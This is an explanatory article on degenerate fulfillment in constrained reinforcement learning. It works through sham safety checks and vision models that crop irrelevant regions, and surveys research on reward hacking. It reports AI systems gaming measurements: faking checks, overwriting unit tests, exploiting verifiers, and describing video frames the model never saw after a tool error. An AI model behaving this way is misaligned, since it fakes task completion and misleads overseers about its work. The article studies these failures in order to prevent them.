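# Degenerate fulfillment of coverage and participation constraints in constrained reinforcement learning

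## Minimum requirements and why agents meet them in the cheapest way

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot controller, game player or language model learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase expected reward. Designers often want something besides high reward. A patrol robot should pass every door on its route, a language model should look up a fact before stating it, and a plant controller should run occasional safety checks even though they slow the work. One common way to get such behavior is to set a minimum requirement, a constraint that some measured quantity reach at least a set level.

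A coverage constraint is a requirement on how widely an agent visits states or varies its behavior. A participation constraint is a requirement on how often an action, a tool, a check or another agent takes part. (In economics, "participation constraint" means instead that joining an arrangement must be worthwhile.) Each constraint has a purpose, such as catching faults, and a measurement, such as a count of logged checks. Degenerate fulfillment is meeting the requirement as measured through behavior that does not serve its purpose and gives up less reward than behavior that would. The research literature has no settled name for this, but a short calculation by hand shows why it happens.

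### The constrained problem as a linear program

A Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequential decision problem, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, adds further quantities that accumulate in the same way as reward, each with a limit on its expected total. The usual reference for the theory is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) took its framework from that book and introduced the first general-purpose method for training neural-network policies under constraints with a guarantee that every update would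 nearly satisfy them. Its experiments used simulated robots that had to walk while respecting safety limits.

Achiam and colleagues wrote their constraints as caps, requiring the expected cost of a policy to stay at or below a limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses minimums, requiring each extra quantity to stay at or above a set level. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, since multiplying by minus one turns one into the other, but they lead to different behavior. An agent can meet a cap on collisions by doing less, and standing still is often enough. To meet a minimum, it must produce something that the measuring device accepts. An agent can get around a cap by causing harm where the sensor can't detect it, but a cap never requires it to find a source of the measured quantity. Meeting a minimum also tends to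 reduce reward, because there would be no need to require checks that the agent already ran often enough for its own benefit.

The problem becomes much easier to see after a change of variables. Instead of asking what the agent does in each state, ask what share of its time it spends on each pair of state and action. This share is the occupancy measure, written ρ(s,a). *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes it as a weighted long-run proportion of time, the weights being the discount factors, so that early steps count for more. Expected reward is then just the reward of each pair multiplied by its share and added up. The same holds for the required quantity. Write r(s,a) for the reward, c(s,a) for the credit (the amount a behavior adds to the quantity that the requirement measures) and b for the required level. The whole problem reads:

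```
maximize    Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a)
subject to  Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a) ≥ b
            Σₐ ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′)   for every state s
            ρ(s,a) ≥ 0
```

The third line requires the time spent in a state to equal the time that begins there, given by the starting distribution μ, plus the time that flows in from other states through the transition probabilities P. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) derives this equation and shows that every ρ satisfying it belongs to some policy. That policy's probability of taking action a in state s is ρ(s,a) divided by the total time spent in s. Since the objective and all the constraints are linear in ρ, this is a linear program, which textbook methods can solve exactly when there aren't too many states and actions. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states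 the program in the same lower-bound form.

The functions r and c describe the designer's wishes in this program, but neither includes the purpose of the requirement. If two behaviors earn the same credit, only their rewards distinguish them in the program.

### A check and a sham check

Suppose a controller has one state and three actions. An ordinary task step gives a reward of 1. A real check takes the whole step, so the controller does no work and the reward is 0. A sham check triggers the sensor that counts checks while the controller continues most of its work, and the reward is 0.9. The sensor adds 1 to its count for either kind of check. The designer requires checks to make up at least 20% of steps.

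A controller that met the requirement as intended would spend 80% of its steps on the task and 20% on real checks, for an average reward of 0.80 per step. Replacing the real checks with sham ones raises the average to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. This is the highest average the constraint allows, so the optimal policy performs no real checks.

The designer may notice that faults still go undetected and conclude that 20% was too lenient. If the requirement is raised to 40%, the optimal policy performs twice as many sham checks and gets a reward of 0.96.

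| Required share of checks | Reward with real checks | Reward with sham checks | Real checks at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.98 | none |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.96 | none |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.94 | none |

The gap between the reward columns widens as the requirement rises, because each additional check earns the agent 0.9 more reward if it is faked than if it is done honestly. A stricter requirement therefore makes honest compliance relatively less attractive here.

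If each real check has a value v that the reward leaves out, honest compliance is worth 0.80 + 0.2v a step, against 1 with no checks, so the requirement makes sense only if v exceeds 1. The sham policy is worth 0.98 whatever v is. It therefore leaves the designer 0.02 a step worse off than having no checks and, if v exceeds 1, worse off by even more than that compared with honest compliance.

### The multiplier as a price

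The standard tool for a problem like this is the Lagrangian, which folds the constraint into the objective. It gives the constraint a nonnegative weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and adds the weighted surplus or shortfall to the reward:

```
L(ρ, λ) = Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a) + λ [ Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a) − b ]
        = Σ ρ(s,a) [ r(s,a) + λ c(s,a) ] − λ b
```

For any fixed λ, the last term is a constant, and the rest is an ordinary decision problem in which the agent receives each step's reward plus λ times its credit. Solving the constrained problem means finding the λ at which the best policy just satisfies the requirement.

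Paternain and colleagues define P(ξ) as the best reward available when the requirement is tightened by ξ. At the optimum, the multiplier λ is the downward slope of P, or the reward lost per unit of tightening, which economists call a shadow price. Paternain and colleagues prove that P is concave, using the fact that a mixture of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Concavity implies that λ cannot fall as the requirement rises. They also use it to show that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the requirement with room to spare. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already worked out the dual linear program for countably many states and shown that there is no duality gap in that setting.

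In the sham-check example, the best reward under a requirement b is 1 − 0.1b, so the multiplier λ is 0.1. The designer, who had real checks in mind, expected 1 − b and a multiplier of 1. At λ = 0.1, a task step earns 1, a sham check earns 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and a real check earns 0.1. The optimum can mix task steps and sham checks because they earn the same. Changing λ doesn't narrow the 0.9 gap between sham and real checks, because λ is added equally to both.

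If the multiplier is well below the reward the designer expected the agent to give up for the intended behavior, the agent may therefore be meeting the constraint in some other way that gives up less reward. The intended behavior could also require giving up less reward than the designer expected.

### Cost per unit of credit

The example generalizes with one line of algebra. Let the best action that earns no credit pay r₀, and let action a pay rₐ and earn credit cₐ. Define its cost per unit of credit as

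```
kₐ = (r₀ − rₐ) / cₐ
```

Each use of action a loses r₀ − rₐ in reward, which equals kₐ times the credit gained. The total loss is therefore the sum over actions of kₐ times the credit from a. This sum is at least the lowest k times the total credit, which must be at least b, so every policy that meets the requirement loses at least b times the lowest k. A policy that earns exactly b credit, all from the action with the lowest k, reaches this bound and is therefore optimal. The multiplier equals the lowest k, which is the reward that action loses per unit of credit.

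The argument also holds for problems with more than one state. The same proof works with whole policies in place of actions, because occupancy measures can be mixed in any proportion. In a larger problem, the reward given up by choosing a behavior includes its effect on later rewards. A robot that must drive across the building to read a gauge gives up reward for the trip as well as for the reading, so faking the reading from where it stands has a larger advantage than the one-state example suggests.

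kₐ does not depend on how well a behavior serves the purpose. A sensor that catches some sham checks changes only the denominator. If it caught half of them and gave those no credit, the cost of shams per unit of credit would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. The cost for real checks would still be 1, so the optimal policy would use 40% of steps for shams and none for real checks.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) prove a result closely related to this rule in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* They consider an agent who divides a budget of effort among several activities, while an evaluator sees only the features that the effort produces, such as a test score. If less than one unit of effort in other activities can match or exceed the features that one unit of the intended effort yields, the agent puts no effort into the intended activity. This holds for every evaluation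 rule under which improving a feature never lowers the agent's reward and there is always at least one feature whose improvement raises it, so rescaling the rewards does not change the result.

### Constraints, bonuses and graded rules

Many training setups that seem to impose a requirement actually use a bonus, a reward term added for each instance of the required behavior. A bonus acts like a constraint whose multiplier, the weight on the bonus, is fixed in advance by the designer. This weight is hard to choose because, as Paternain and colleagues point out, it has no straightforward relation to the level of the constrained quantity that the final policy achieves.

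In the example, the agent never checks if the bonus per check is below 0.1, and makes a sham check on every step if it is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, all mixtures of task steps and sham checks tie, so which one the agent learns depends on incidental details of training. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the same point with a two-action problem in which the agent must take a reward-reducing action at least half the time. Even with the correct multiplier, other policies, including those that never randomize, score as well as the right one. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple problem whose desired policy no linear combination of the rewards can induce. Its remedy is to include the multipliers in the state, so that the policy can respond to their current values.

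A true constraint does limit the damage, since the 20% constraint leads to sham checks on 20% of steps, while a bonus of 1 per check, which offsets all the reward lost to an honest check, leads to them on 100%. Neither produces real checks, and algorithms that search for the multiplier automatically do not change this. These algorithms, called primal-dual methods, raise λ while the measured quantity falls short and lower it when there is a surplus. In the example, λ rises from zero to 0.1, where sham checks become worthwhile, and it stops rising once they increase the measured share. The policy may swing between extremes on the way, and the requirement may hold only on average over runs or time. A learner that has found the sham check never encounters a value of λ at which real checks are the best way to earn credit.

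A third arrangement replaces the running average with a grader, a program or second model that inspects a finished episode and passes or fails it. The training code then contains no multiplier. If a failed episode earns no reward, the agent still does best by passing with the least possible loss of task reward, and for a rule of at least 20 registered checks in 100 steps, that means 20 sham checks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes this behavior in language models that are supposed to infer a general rule from labeled examples. Models trained against an automatic verifier exploited its unstated assumptions about what counts as correct, and produced outputs that met its criteria without the reasoning the task was meant to elicit. They did not have to tamper with the verifier, unlike coding agents that overwrite unit tests or delete assertions.

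All of this applies to training, where an optimizer changes the policy. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting flawed rewards in training from exploiting a flawed task description in deployment. A deployed model told to search twice before answering is subject to no multiplier and earns no reward. If it runs two empty searches, a habit from training is a plausible cause, but the linear program does not prove it.

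### Relation to specification gaming and reward hacking

Degenerate fulfillment is a form of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their cases, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They remark that a designer who leaves out one of several criteria makes the specification broader and potentially easier to satisfy with a degenerate solution. In degenerate fulfillment, the flawed specification is the added requirement, and the main reward may be sound. The motive also differs a little, because the Lego arm gained reward it had not earned, whereas the sham-checking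 controller gets less reward than it would with no requirement but more than it would by complying honestly.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such cases into flawed reward signals, which call for a change in what the agent is rewarded for, and insufficiently constrained environments, which call for bug fixes or explicit constraints. It concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. Minimum requirements show one reason why, since the constraint a designer adds as a fix can itself be the flawed signal. Researchers disagree about how much constraints help in general. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) proposes them as a mitigation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, accept that constraints can prevent misbehavior but object that using them only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints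 and weights. This objection seems right for minimum requirements, and the formal work on reward hacking helps explain why.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The paper proves that when the agent may use any randomized policy, every pair is hackable unless the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. The proof uses the same linearity as the linear program. Expected reward is a weighted sum of visit counts, and apart from these exceptions, any two sets of weights will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

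Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives to plain reward maximization. But moving a requirement from the reward into a constraint doesn't remove the conflict between measured and intended credit. Both are weighted sums of visit counts, as rewards are, so the theorem still applies. For example, a policy with 20% sham checks scores higher on measured credit than a policy with 10% real checks, but lower on intended credit.

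One complaint about that definition is that it is too broad, since a single misordered pair of policies is enough to meet it. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls less strict. They start from a base policy that represents normal behavior. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and it is hackable if a policy that maximizes it can earn less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive as humans typically do. When the researchers optimized average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The median true reward, the negative of total commute time, fell from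 about −2,280 for the base policy to about −57,380.

The sham check fits this definition. Suppose the base policy is a controller that performs real checks on 20% of its steps and never performs a sham. The sensor count and the true count always agree on its data, so their correlation is 1. But a policy that maximizes the sensor count may perform only shams, which makes its true count zero. Even a careful designer can miss this problem, because testing the sensor on behavior from before training will reveal no fault.

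### Where the rule stops holding

The cost-per-credit rule assumes that the behavior losing the least reward per unit of credit can supply all the credit in the time available. Suppose the sensor registers only 15 of every 100 sham checks. A sham check then loses 0.1 / 0.15, or about 0.67, of reward per unit of credit, still less than a real check. But doing only sham checks would give a measured share of 15%, short of the required 20%. Solving the linear program gives about 94% sham checks, 6% real checks and no ordinary task steps, for a reward of about 0.85. The agent includes real checks because time is limited and they earn more credit per step. The multiplier is about 1.06, so a value close to the 1 that the designer originally expected does not show that most checks are real.

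Combining several requirements can also change which behavior takes the least effort, sometimes in the designer's favor. Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Suppose a unit of effort adds 3 to the test score if spent on cheating, 3 to the homework score if spent on copying, and 2 to each score if spent on studying. Cheating then raises the test score more than studying does, and copying raises the homework score more. But to replace one unit of study, the student needs two-thirds of a unit of cheating and two-thirds of a unit of copying, which is more than one unit in total. Some weighting of test and homework therefore makes it best to spend all effort on study. If cheating and copying each added 5, four-fifths of a unit in total would replace the unit of study, and no weighting would make it best to only study. Similarly,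 with minimum requirements, a real check that counts toward two requirements can take less effort than two shams that each count toward only one, as when the real check takes 1 unit of effort and each sham takes 0.6.

Some coverage constraints do not assign a fixed credit to each step. The entropy of the occupancy measure, a common measure of how evenly an agent spreads its time, rises more when the agent visits a rare state than when it visits a familiar one, so the credit for a visit depends on the rest of the policy. The argument still holds if the fixed credit is replaced with the credit for one more visit, but the optimum will usually combine several behaviors that give up little reward for the credit they earn, rather than use only one.

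The rule differs from practice mostly because it describes an optimum that learning algorithms often don't reach. An agent that never finds the sham check cannot exploit it. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution where a poorer one would stay closer to what the designer meant. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, but they also observe that better optimization often changes behavior suddenly. In one training run, a simulated running robot learned a cartwheel that outperformed earlier gaits by so much that it broke the simulator. If a half-trained agent performs real checks, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will still perform them after more training.

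Evidence from current language models is consistent with the rule. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text-based games built so that hacks can be verified. Across most models and games, the rate of hacking rose steadily with task difficulty, as expected if harder tasks make honest play take more effort relative to the shortcut. The experiment did not measure effort per unit of credit, so it supports the rule only indirectly. Instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When models kept a memory from game to game, hacking tended to recur once it had begun.

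## Vision models required to zoom into images

A close counterpart to the sham check occurs in vision-language models, which take an image and a text question and write an answer. These models usually encode the whole image once, often at reduced resolution, so they can miss a street sign that fills a tiny part of a large photograph. Developers therefore give some models a crop tool. The model specifies a rectangle, and the tool returns an enlarged copy of that region for the model to use as it continues reasoning. Models trained only to answer correctly often stop using the tool, so developers require its use or reward it. However, a crop takes only a short command, and the model can satisfy such a requirement without choosing a relevant region.

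### A minimum rate of image operations

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, write this requirement as an explicit participation constraint. Their model, also called Pixel Reasoner, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. It has two image operations, zooming into part of an image and selecting frames from a video. For a question x and a response y, let r(x,y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Let u(y) be 1 if the response uses at least one image operation and 0 otherwise, and let n(y) be the number of operations. The training problem is then:

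```
maximize    E[ r(x,y) ]
subject to  RaPR(x) = E[ u(y) ] ≥ H    for each question x
            n(y) ≤ N                   for each response y
```

RaPR, the "rate of pixel-space reasoning", is the share of responses to a question that use an image operation. The first constraint is the minimum requirement, and the second is a cap that keeps responses short.

Su and colleagues introduced the minimum to break what they call a learning trap. Before any training on the operations, the base model used them in about 20% of its responses to training questions. Roughly 41% of those responses had an execution error, and only 23% were correct, compared with 49.5% of responses that used only text. The gap may be partly because the model tries the operations on harder questions. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that already scores well, so it suppresses the operations before the model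 has had enough practice to benefit from them. Many training questions also don't require a closer look, so the model loses little when it stops using the operations.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate 7,500 worked examples, 5,500 of which used image operations. When they then applied reinforcement learning with no reward for using the operations, the rate of use still fell from about 55% to zero within 240 training steps.

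Their remedy turns the two constraints into reward terms by Lagrangian relaxation:

```
r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + α · max(H − RaPR(x), 0) · u(y) + β · min(N − n(y), 0)
```

The α term rewards a response for using an operation, but only while the rate for that question is below H. The β term subtracts a small penalty for each operation beyond N. This differs from the textbook Lagrangian in two ways. Su and colleagues clip both terms at zero, because otherwise the β term would reward the model for using fewer than N operations. They also give the α reward only to responses that use an operation, because a reward based only on the average rate would not favor one response over another. They mention that an algorithm could tune α and β during training, but they set them by hand to 0.5 and 0.05, with H = 0.3 and N = 1.

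A true multiplier rises until the agent meets the requirement, but here α is fixed, and the bonus for using an operation, α(H − RaPR), shrinks to zero as the rate reaches H. If using an operation lowers the chance of a correct answer by k, the bonus offsets that loss only until the rate reaches H − k/α. For k = 0.05 that rate is 0.2, below the required 0.3, and for k of 0.15 or more no positive rate can be sustained. The reward can therefore secure the minimum only once the operations no longer reduce accuracy, and until then it in effect encourages the model to practice them.

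Even a small bonus can have a large effect on training, because the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares responses only with others to the same question. The researchers sampled eight responses per question, so the bonus is 0.0875 if one response uses an operation, 0.025 if two do, and zero if three or more do. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight responses are correct and only one of them crops, their rewards differ only by the bonus. The cropping response then scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, whether the bonus is 0.0875 or a tenth of that. A small bonus therefore has its greatest relative effect on questions where all the responses succeed, which are also where the model least needs to crop, and on questions where they all fail.

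One comparison run shows degenerate fulfillment directly. The worked examples normally include deliberate mistakes, such as a crop of the wrong region followed by a correction, but Su and colleagues trained this variant without them. At first, the model used image operations more often, and a larger share of them failed. Its responses contained error messages but still reached correct answers, because the model ignored the tool's output and reasoned from text. It collected separate rewards for the operation and the answer. In one transcript, the frame-selection tool returns an error and the model describes the frames as if it had seen them. The function u(y) is 1 for both a failed call and a useful zoom, so the cost-per-credit rule favors whichever takes less effort.

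With the corrections included, the rate of use dropped for about 50 steps, stayed flat for another 150, and then climbed to about 80%. Accuracy on V\*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in high-resolution photographs, was 84.3%, compared with 81.1% for training without the bonus and 80.1% for the variant without corrections. The bonus for a question stops once the rate of use on that question passes 30%, so it cannot account for most of the climb. Su and colleagues attribute the high final rate to the many training questions that depend on visual detail.

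### Crops that miss the object

Frequent tool use and high accuracy together make the constraint look successful. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the crops contained anything useful in Pixel Reasoner and DeepEyes, another 7-billion-parameter model that learned to crop through reinforcement learning. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the DeepEyes reward as a bonus for any response that contains both a correct answer and a tool call, whether or not the call contributed to the answer.

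The audit used V\*, where a model that relies on its tool should find a small object and then describe it. Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4o each crop and the question, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. They counted tool use as faithful if at least one crop in the response passed. Tool use was faithful in 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's.

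These figures show that a model can call the tool and answer correctly without the call having found the evidence. They are less reliable as a count of sham crops, because the procedure appears to classify a correct answer with no crop as unfaithful. Su and colleagues report that Pixel Reasoner used image operations on about 79% of V\* questions. If that rate held in the audit, answers without a crop could make up as much as 27% of the correct ones, and the share with only off-target crops would be between 30% and 57%. The judge can also miss sham crops, since it accepts a crop that shows one object when the question asks how two objects relate.

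The audit also can't detect a model that makes a relevant crop and then doesn't use it. Hou and colleagues tested for this by masking the returned images, replacing them with noise or a random region, or removing them. Pixel Reasoner's final answer changed in 1% to 4% of cases, and DeepEyes's in about 5% to 6%. Very few of these answers depended on what the crops showed, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model hadn't used the crop, because it still has the original image and may recover the detail from there.

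It is harder to say whether the constraint caused the off-target crops. The explanation is straightforward for DeepEyes, which earned a bonus for every correct answer with a call, but Pixel Reasoner earned no bonus on questions where it already cropped in more than 30% of responses. However, GRPO assigns the same credit to every token in a successful response, so a harmless crop is reinforced along with the correct answer. Some of the off-target cropping may have begun because of the bonus and continued because nothing discouraged it.

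### Paying for the first call

A requirement can also fail when a rule against overusing a tool makes avoiding it too attractive. *S1-VL* (2026), a report by ScienceOne AI on a 32-billion-parameter model for scientific questions, describes such a case. The model writes Python code that crops, enlarges or annotates an image. Its original reward gave a weight of 0.5 to a correct answer, 0.3 to consistency and 0.2 to efficient tool use. The efficiency score was full for zero or one call and declined from the second call on. The consistency score averaged two checks, on whether the reasoning supported the answer and whether the last crop contained enough information to answer the question.

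The model learned never to call the tool. A response without a call got the full efficiency score and skipped the check on the crop. The developers then set the efficiency score for zero calls to zero, reduced that score's weight to 0.1, and added a bonus of 0.1 for at least one call. The table gives the total reward for a correct, well-reasoned answer under each version, assuming a response with no crop gets its consistency score from the reasoning alone.

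| Behavior | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, crop has the evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call, crop lacks the evidence | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Under the original reward, calling the tool could score higher than not calling it only if it made the answer more accurate. The revised reward gives a single useless crop 0.05 more than no crop. Because it also checks the last crop and rewards a well-aimed one more, it is harder to exploit than a flat bonus. But a relevant crop adds the same 0.20 even when the model could have answered without zooming. A second call lowers the total by only about 0.005, so one call is the best choice unless further calls improve accuracy or the final crop.

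*S1-VL* presents steadier reward curves as evidence that the collapse had ended, but a policy that makes one perfunctory call per question could produce similar curves. Accuracy is better evidence. The final stage of training, which used the revised reward, raised accuracy on HRBench-4K, a benchmark of very large images, from 86.4% to 91.4%, but this comparison covers the whole stage and doesn't isolate the effect of the calls.

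Models can also use tools more often but less coherently. In *Pixelis*, Zhou (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with tools for zooming, outlining objects, tracking them and reading text. Zhou's curiosity bonus depends on prediction error, so it rewards tool steps with unexpected visual results instead of adding a fixed amount per call. Zhou measured the share of steps in a response that were valid tool steps, and scored the coherence of tool chains by how closely each step's result resembled the previous step's. Over three training runs, adding the curiosity bonus alone raised the share of tool steps but reduced coherence, and the model tended to switch from tool to tool. Rewarding coherence as well, with a light penalty for invalid or overlong chains, gave the best results on both measures.

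Resemblance between neighboring steps is also a proxy. A series of nearly identical crops would score as coherent, and Zhou reports that training with the coherence reward but without the curiosity reward produced redundant chains that stayed too close to one spot and gave less accurate answers. Combining the rewards worked better because each penalized the easiest way to satisfy the other. Similarly, the student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example finds studying worthwhile once it counts toward two scores at the same time.

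### Replacing the crops with black images

Other experiments show that models do depend on their crops when they cannot answer the question without them. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 300 questions about crowded scenes such as bookshelves and street views. For 99% of the questions, the region containing the answer covers at most 1% of the image. They tested nine models with a working crop tool and then with a tool that returned a black image of the same size. The models could make the same calls in both conditions, so a difference in accuracy reflects the content of the crops.

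| Model | V\*, real crops | V\*, black crops | VisualNeedle, real crops | VisualNeedle, black crops | VisualNeedle, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 84.3% | 56.0% | 12.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 75.9% | 31.2% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 91.6% | 86.4% | 31.8% | 15.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 85.3% | 11.4% | 7.7% | 8.3% |

On the new questions, all nine models scored lower with black crops than with real ones, by between 4 and 44 percentage points. Part of this drop may come from black images distracting the model, and the last column gives a rough estimate of that effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 4 points lower with black crops than with no tool, so roughly 40 points of its 44-point drop come from losing what the real crops showed.

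On V\*, the same nine models still scored between 76% and 87% with black crops. This is relevant to the CodeV audit, which used V\*, because a model that can answer most questions from the full image has little to gain from aiming its crops. A quota on such questions mostly adds calls that cannot raise the model's score. Real crops still raised scores by 5 to 21 points, so some V\* questions do require them.

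The number of calls was a poor indicator of how well a model used them. On VisualNeedle, GPT-5.4 averaged 11 crops per question and Gemini 3.1 Pro fewer than 4, yet Gemini answered far more questions correctly. Chen and colleagues evaluated finished models and did not train any, so these results do not test a participation constraint. They do show that the same model can need crops for one set of questions and hardly need them for another.

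Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, found that the accuracy gains from tool training are mostly not evidence that models depend on the tool. They trained two models to crop images and tested them throughout training on six benchmarks, both with the tool and without it. The difference between the two accuracies is the tool's net effect, which equals gains (questions the model gets right only with the tool) minus harms (questions it gets right only without the tool). They also separated cases in which the model called the tool from cases in which the tool's instructions alone changed the answer.

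For example, suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without the tool, and access to the tool fixes 6 errors but spoils 4 correct answers, for a total of 72. After training, the model answers 80 correctly without the tool, and access to it fixes 4 errors and spoils 1 correct answer, for a total of 83. Accuracy with the tool has risen by 11 points, but 10 of those come from the model getting better at answering without it. The remaining point is the net effect of 3 fewer spoiled answers and 2 fewer fixed errors.

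Ma and colleagues found that most of the improvement generally came from the model's own ability. Tool training mainly reduced the harm that the tool did, and made limited progress in correcting errors the model made without the tool. Their result covers two fairly small models and one tool. It also concerns what training adds, so a model could show this pattern even if it depended heavily on its crops before and after training.

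### Rewarding relevant crops

If the tool reward depends on what a crop shows, an off-target crop no longer earns the same credit as a useful one. Hou and colleagues train their own model, CodeV, in this way, with a method they call tool-aware policy optimization. The model writes code to manipulate the image. After each call, a judge model receives the question and the tool's output and decides whether the output provides any useful evidence. It never sees the model's reasoning or code, so the model can't earn credit by describing a bad crop persuasively. The algorithm averages the scores over all calls in a response and adds the average to the reward for a correct answer, with a smaller weight:

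```
R = λ_acc · (answer score) + λ_tool · (average score of the tool outputs)
```

Because the tool scores are averaged, extra calls don't accumulate extra reward. Repeated crops that change nothing, invalid coordinates and similar misuse earn negative scores. For tasks that don't involve searching an image, the tool score stays near zero, because a positive reward would encourage pointless calls. As with Pixel Reasoner, the model first needs worked examples. Hou and colleagues found that without them, the model either exploited the tool reward where this was easy or stopped writing code once they introduced penalties.

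On V\*, CodeV answered correctly and used a relevant crop on 68% of all questions, compared with 50% for DeepEyes and 34% for Pixel Reasoner. Its overall accuracy was 84.8%, the same as that of DeepEyes, so tool use was faithful in about 80% of its correct answers. Part of the gain may arise because the judges used in training and in the audit apply nearly the same criterion, though they are different models. In the tampering test, which is more independent, CodeV's subsequent tool calls changed in 24% to 51% of cases, far more often than those of the other two models. But its final answer changed in only 8% to 10% of cases, often because the model used the original image instead.

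On the larger images in HRBench-8K, CodeV answered 71% of questions correctly, but only 13% of questions had both a correct answer and a relevant crop. More than four in five of its correct answers therefore lacked a relevant crop. The judge also adds to the cost of training, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it suits image operations better than other kinds of tool.

Wang and colleagues add a second use for the judge's verdict. In FaithEyes, the model's tool reward is the share of its calls that run successfully and produce a helpful image:

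```
tool reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / (all calls),   if there is at least one call
```

The model also receives the verdict, with a short explanation, before it continues. If the crop was unhelpful, the system discards it and returns only the explanation, so the model can try another region or go back to the full picture. The same model acts as judge under a different prompt, so the verdict is still available after training without a second model.

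Wang and colleagues separated the two uses by training versions with one or both removed. A much larger model then judged what share of the correct answers that included crops had at least one helpful crop. For this comparison, they kept the images the system would normally discard, so filtering could not inflate the result.

| Version | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FaithEyes | 86.7% | 76.2% | 53.1% |
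| Verdict used only in the reward | 78.8% | 57.0% | 15.7% |
| Verdict shown only to the model | 75.5% | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 72.2% | 33.5% | 4.6% |

On the largest images, each use alone helps little, but the two together help much more. Accuracy on these perception benchmarks rose from 76.1% with neither use to 79.4% with both. The percentages are not comparable with those from the CodeV audit, since they leave out answers without a crop.

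Wang and colleagues also tried gating, giving the tool reward only when the answer was correct. Up to 18% of the model's code then failed to run, and the model eventually stopped using tools, so they made the reward independent of the answer. That leaves the judge as the main safeguard. When they raised the weight of the tool reward well above 0.2, accuracy declined, which they attribute to the model sacrificing correct answers to make calls the judge would approve. Letting a model judge its own crops also carries some risk, because training that changes how it answers could change how strictly it judges. A much stronger outside judge raised the share of helpful crops by only 2 to 3 points, so self-judging does not seem to have been a serious problem in their runs.

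FaithEyes made slightly less than one tool call per question on average. It would still earn the full tool reward for a relevant crop on a question it could answer without one, because the judge checks whether the crop shows the right thing, not whether the model needed it.

### Comparing responses with and without the tool

Judging whether a tool call is necessary requires comparing responses with and without the tool. For each training question, one can sample some of each and reward tool use only if the responses with the tool are more often correct. Suppose the model gives eight of each. If seven are correct in both groups, tool calls on that question get no bonus. If two are correct without the tool and six with it, the calls get a bonus. The model therefore gains nothing by adding a needless crop on an easy question. Ma and colleagues use the same comparison to evaluate models, and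 they mention earlier reward designs that estimate how useful a call is.

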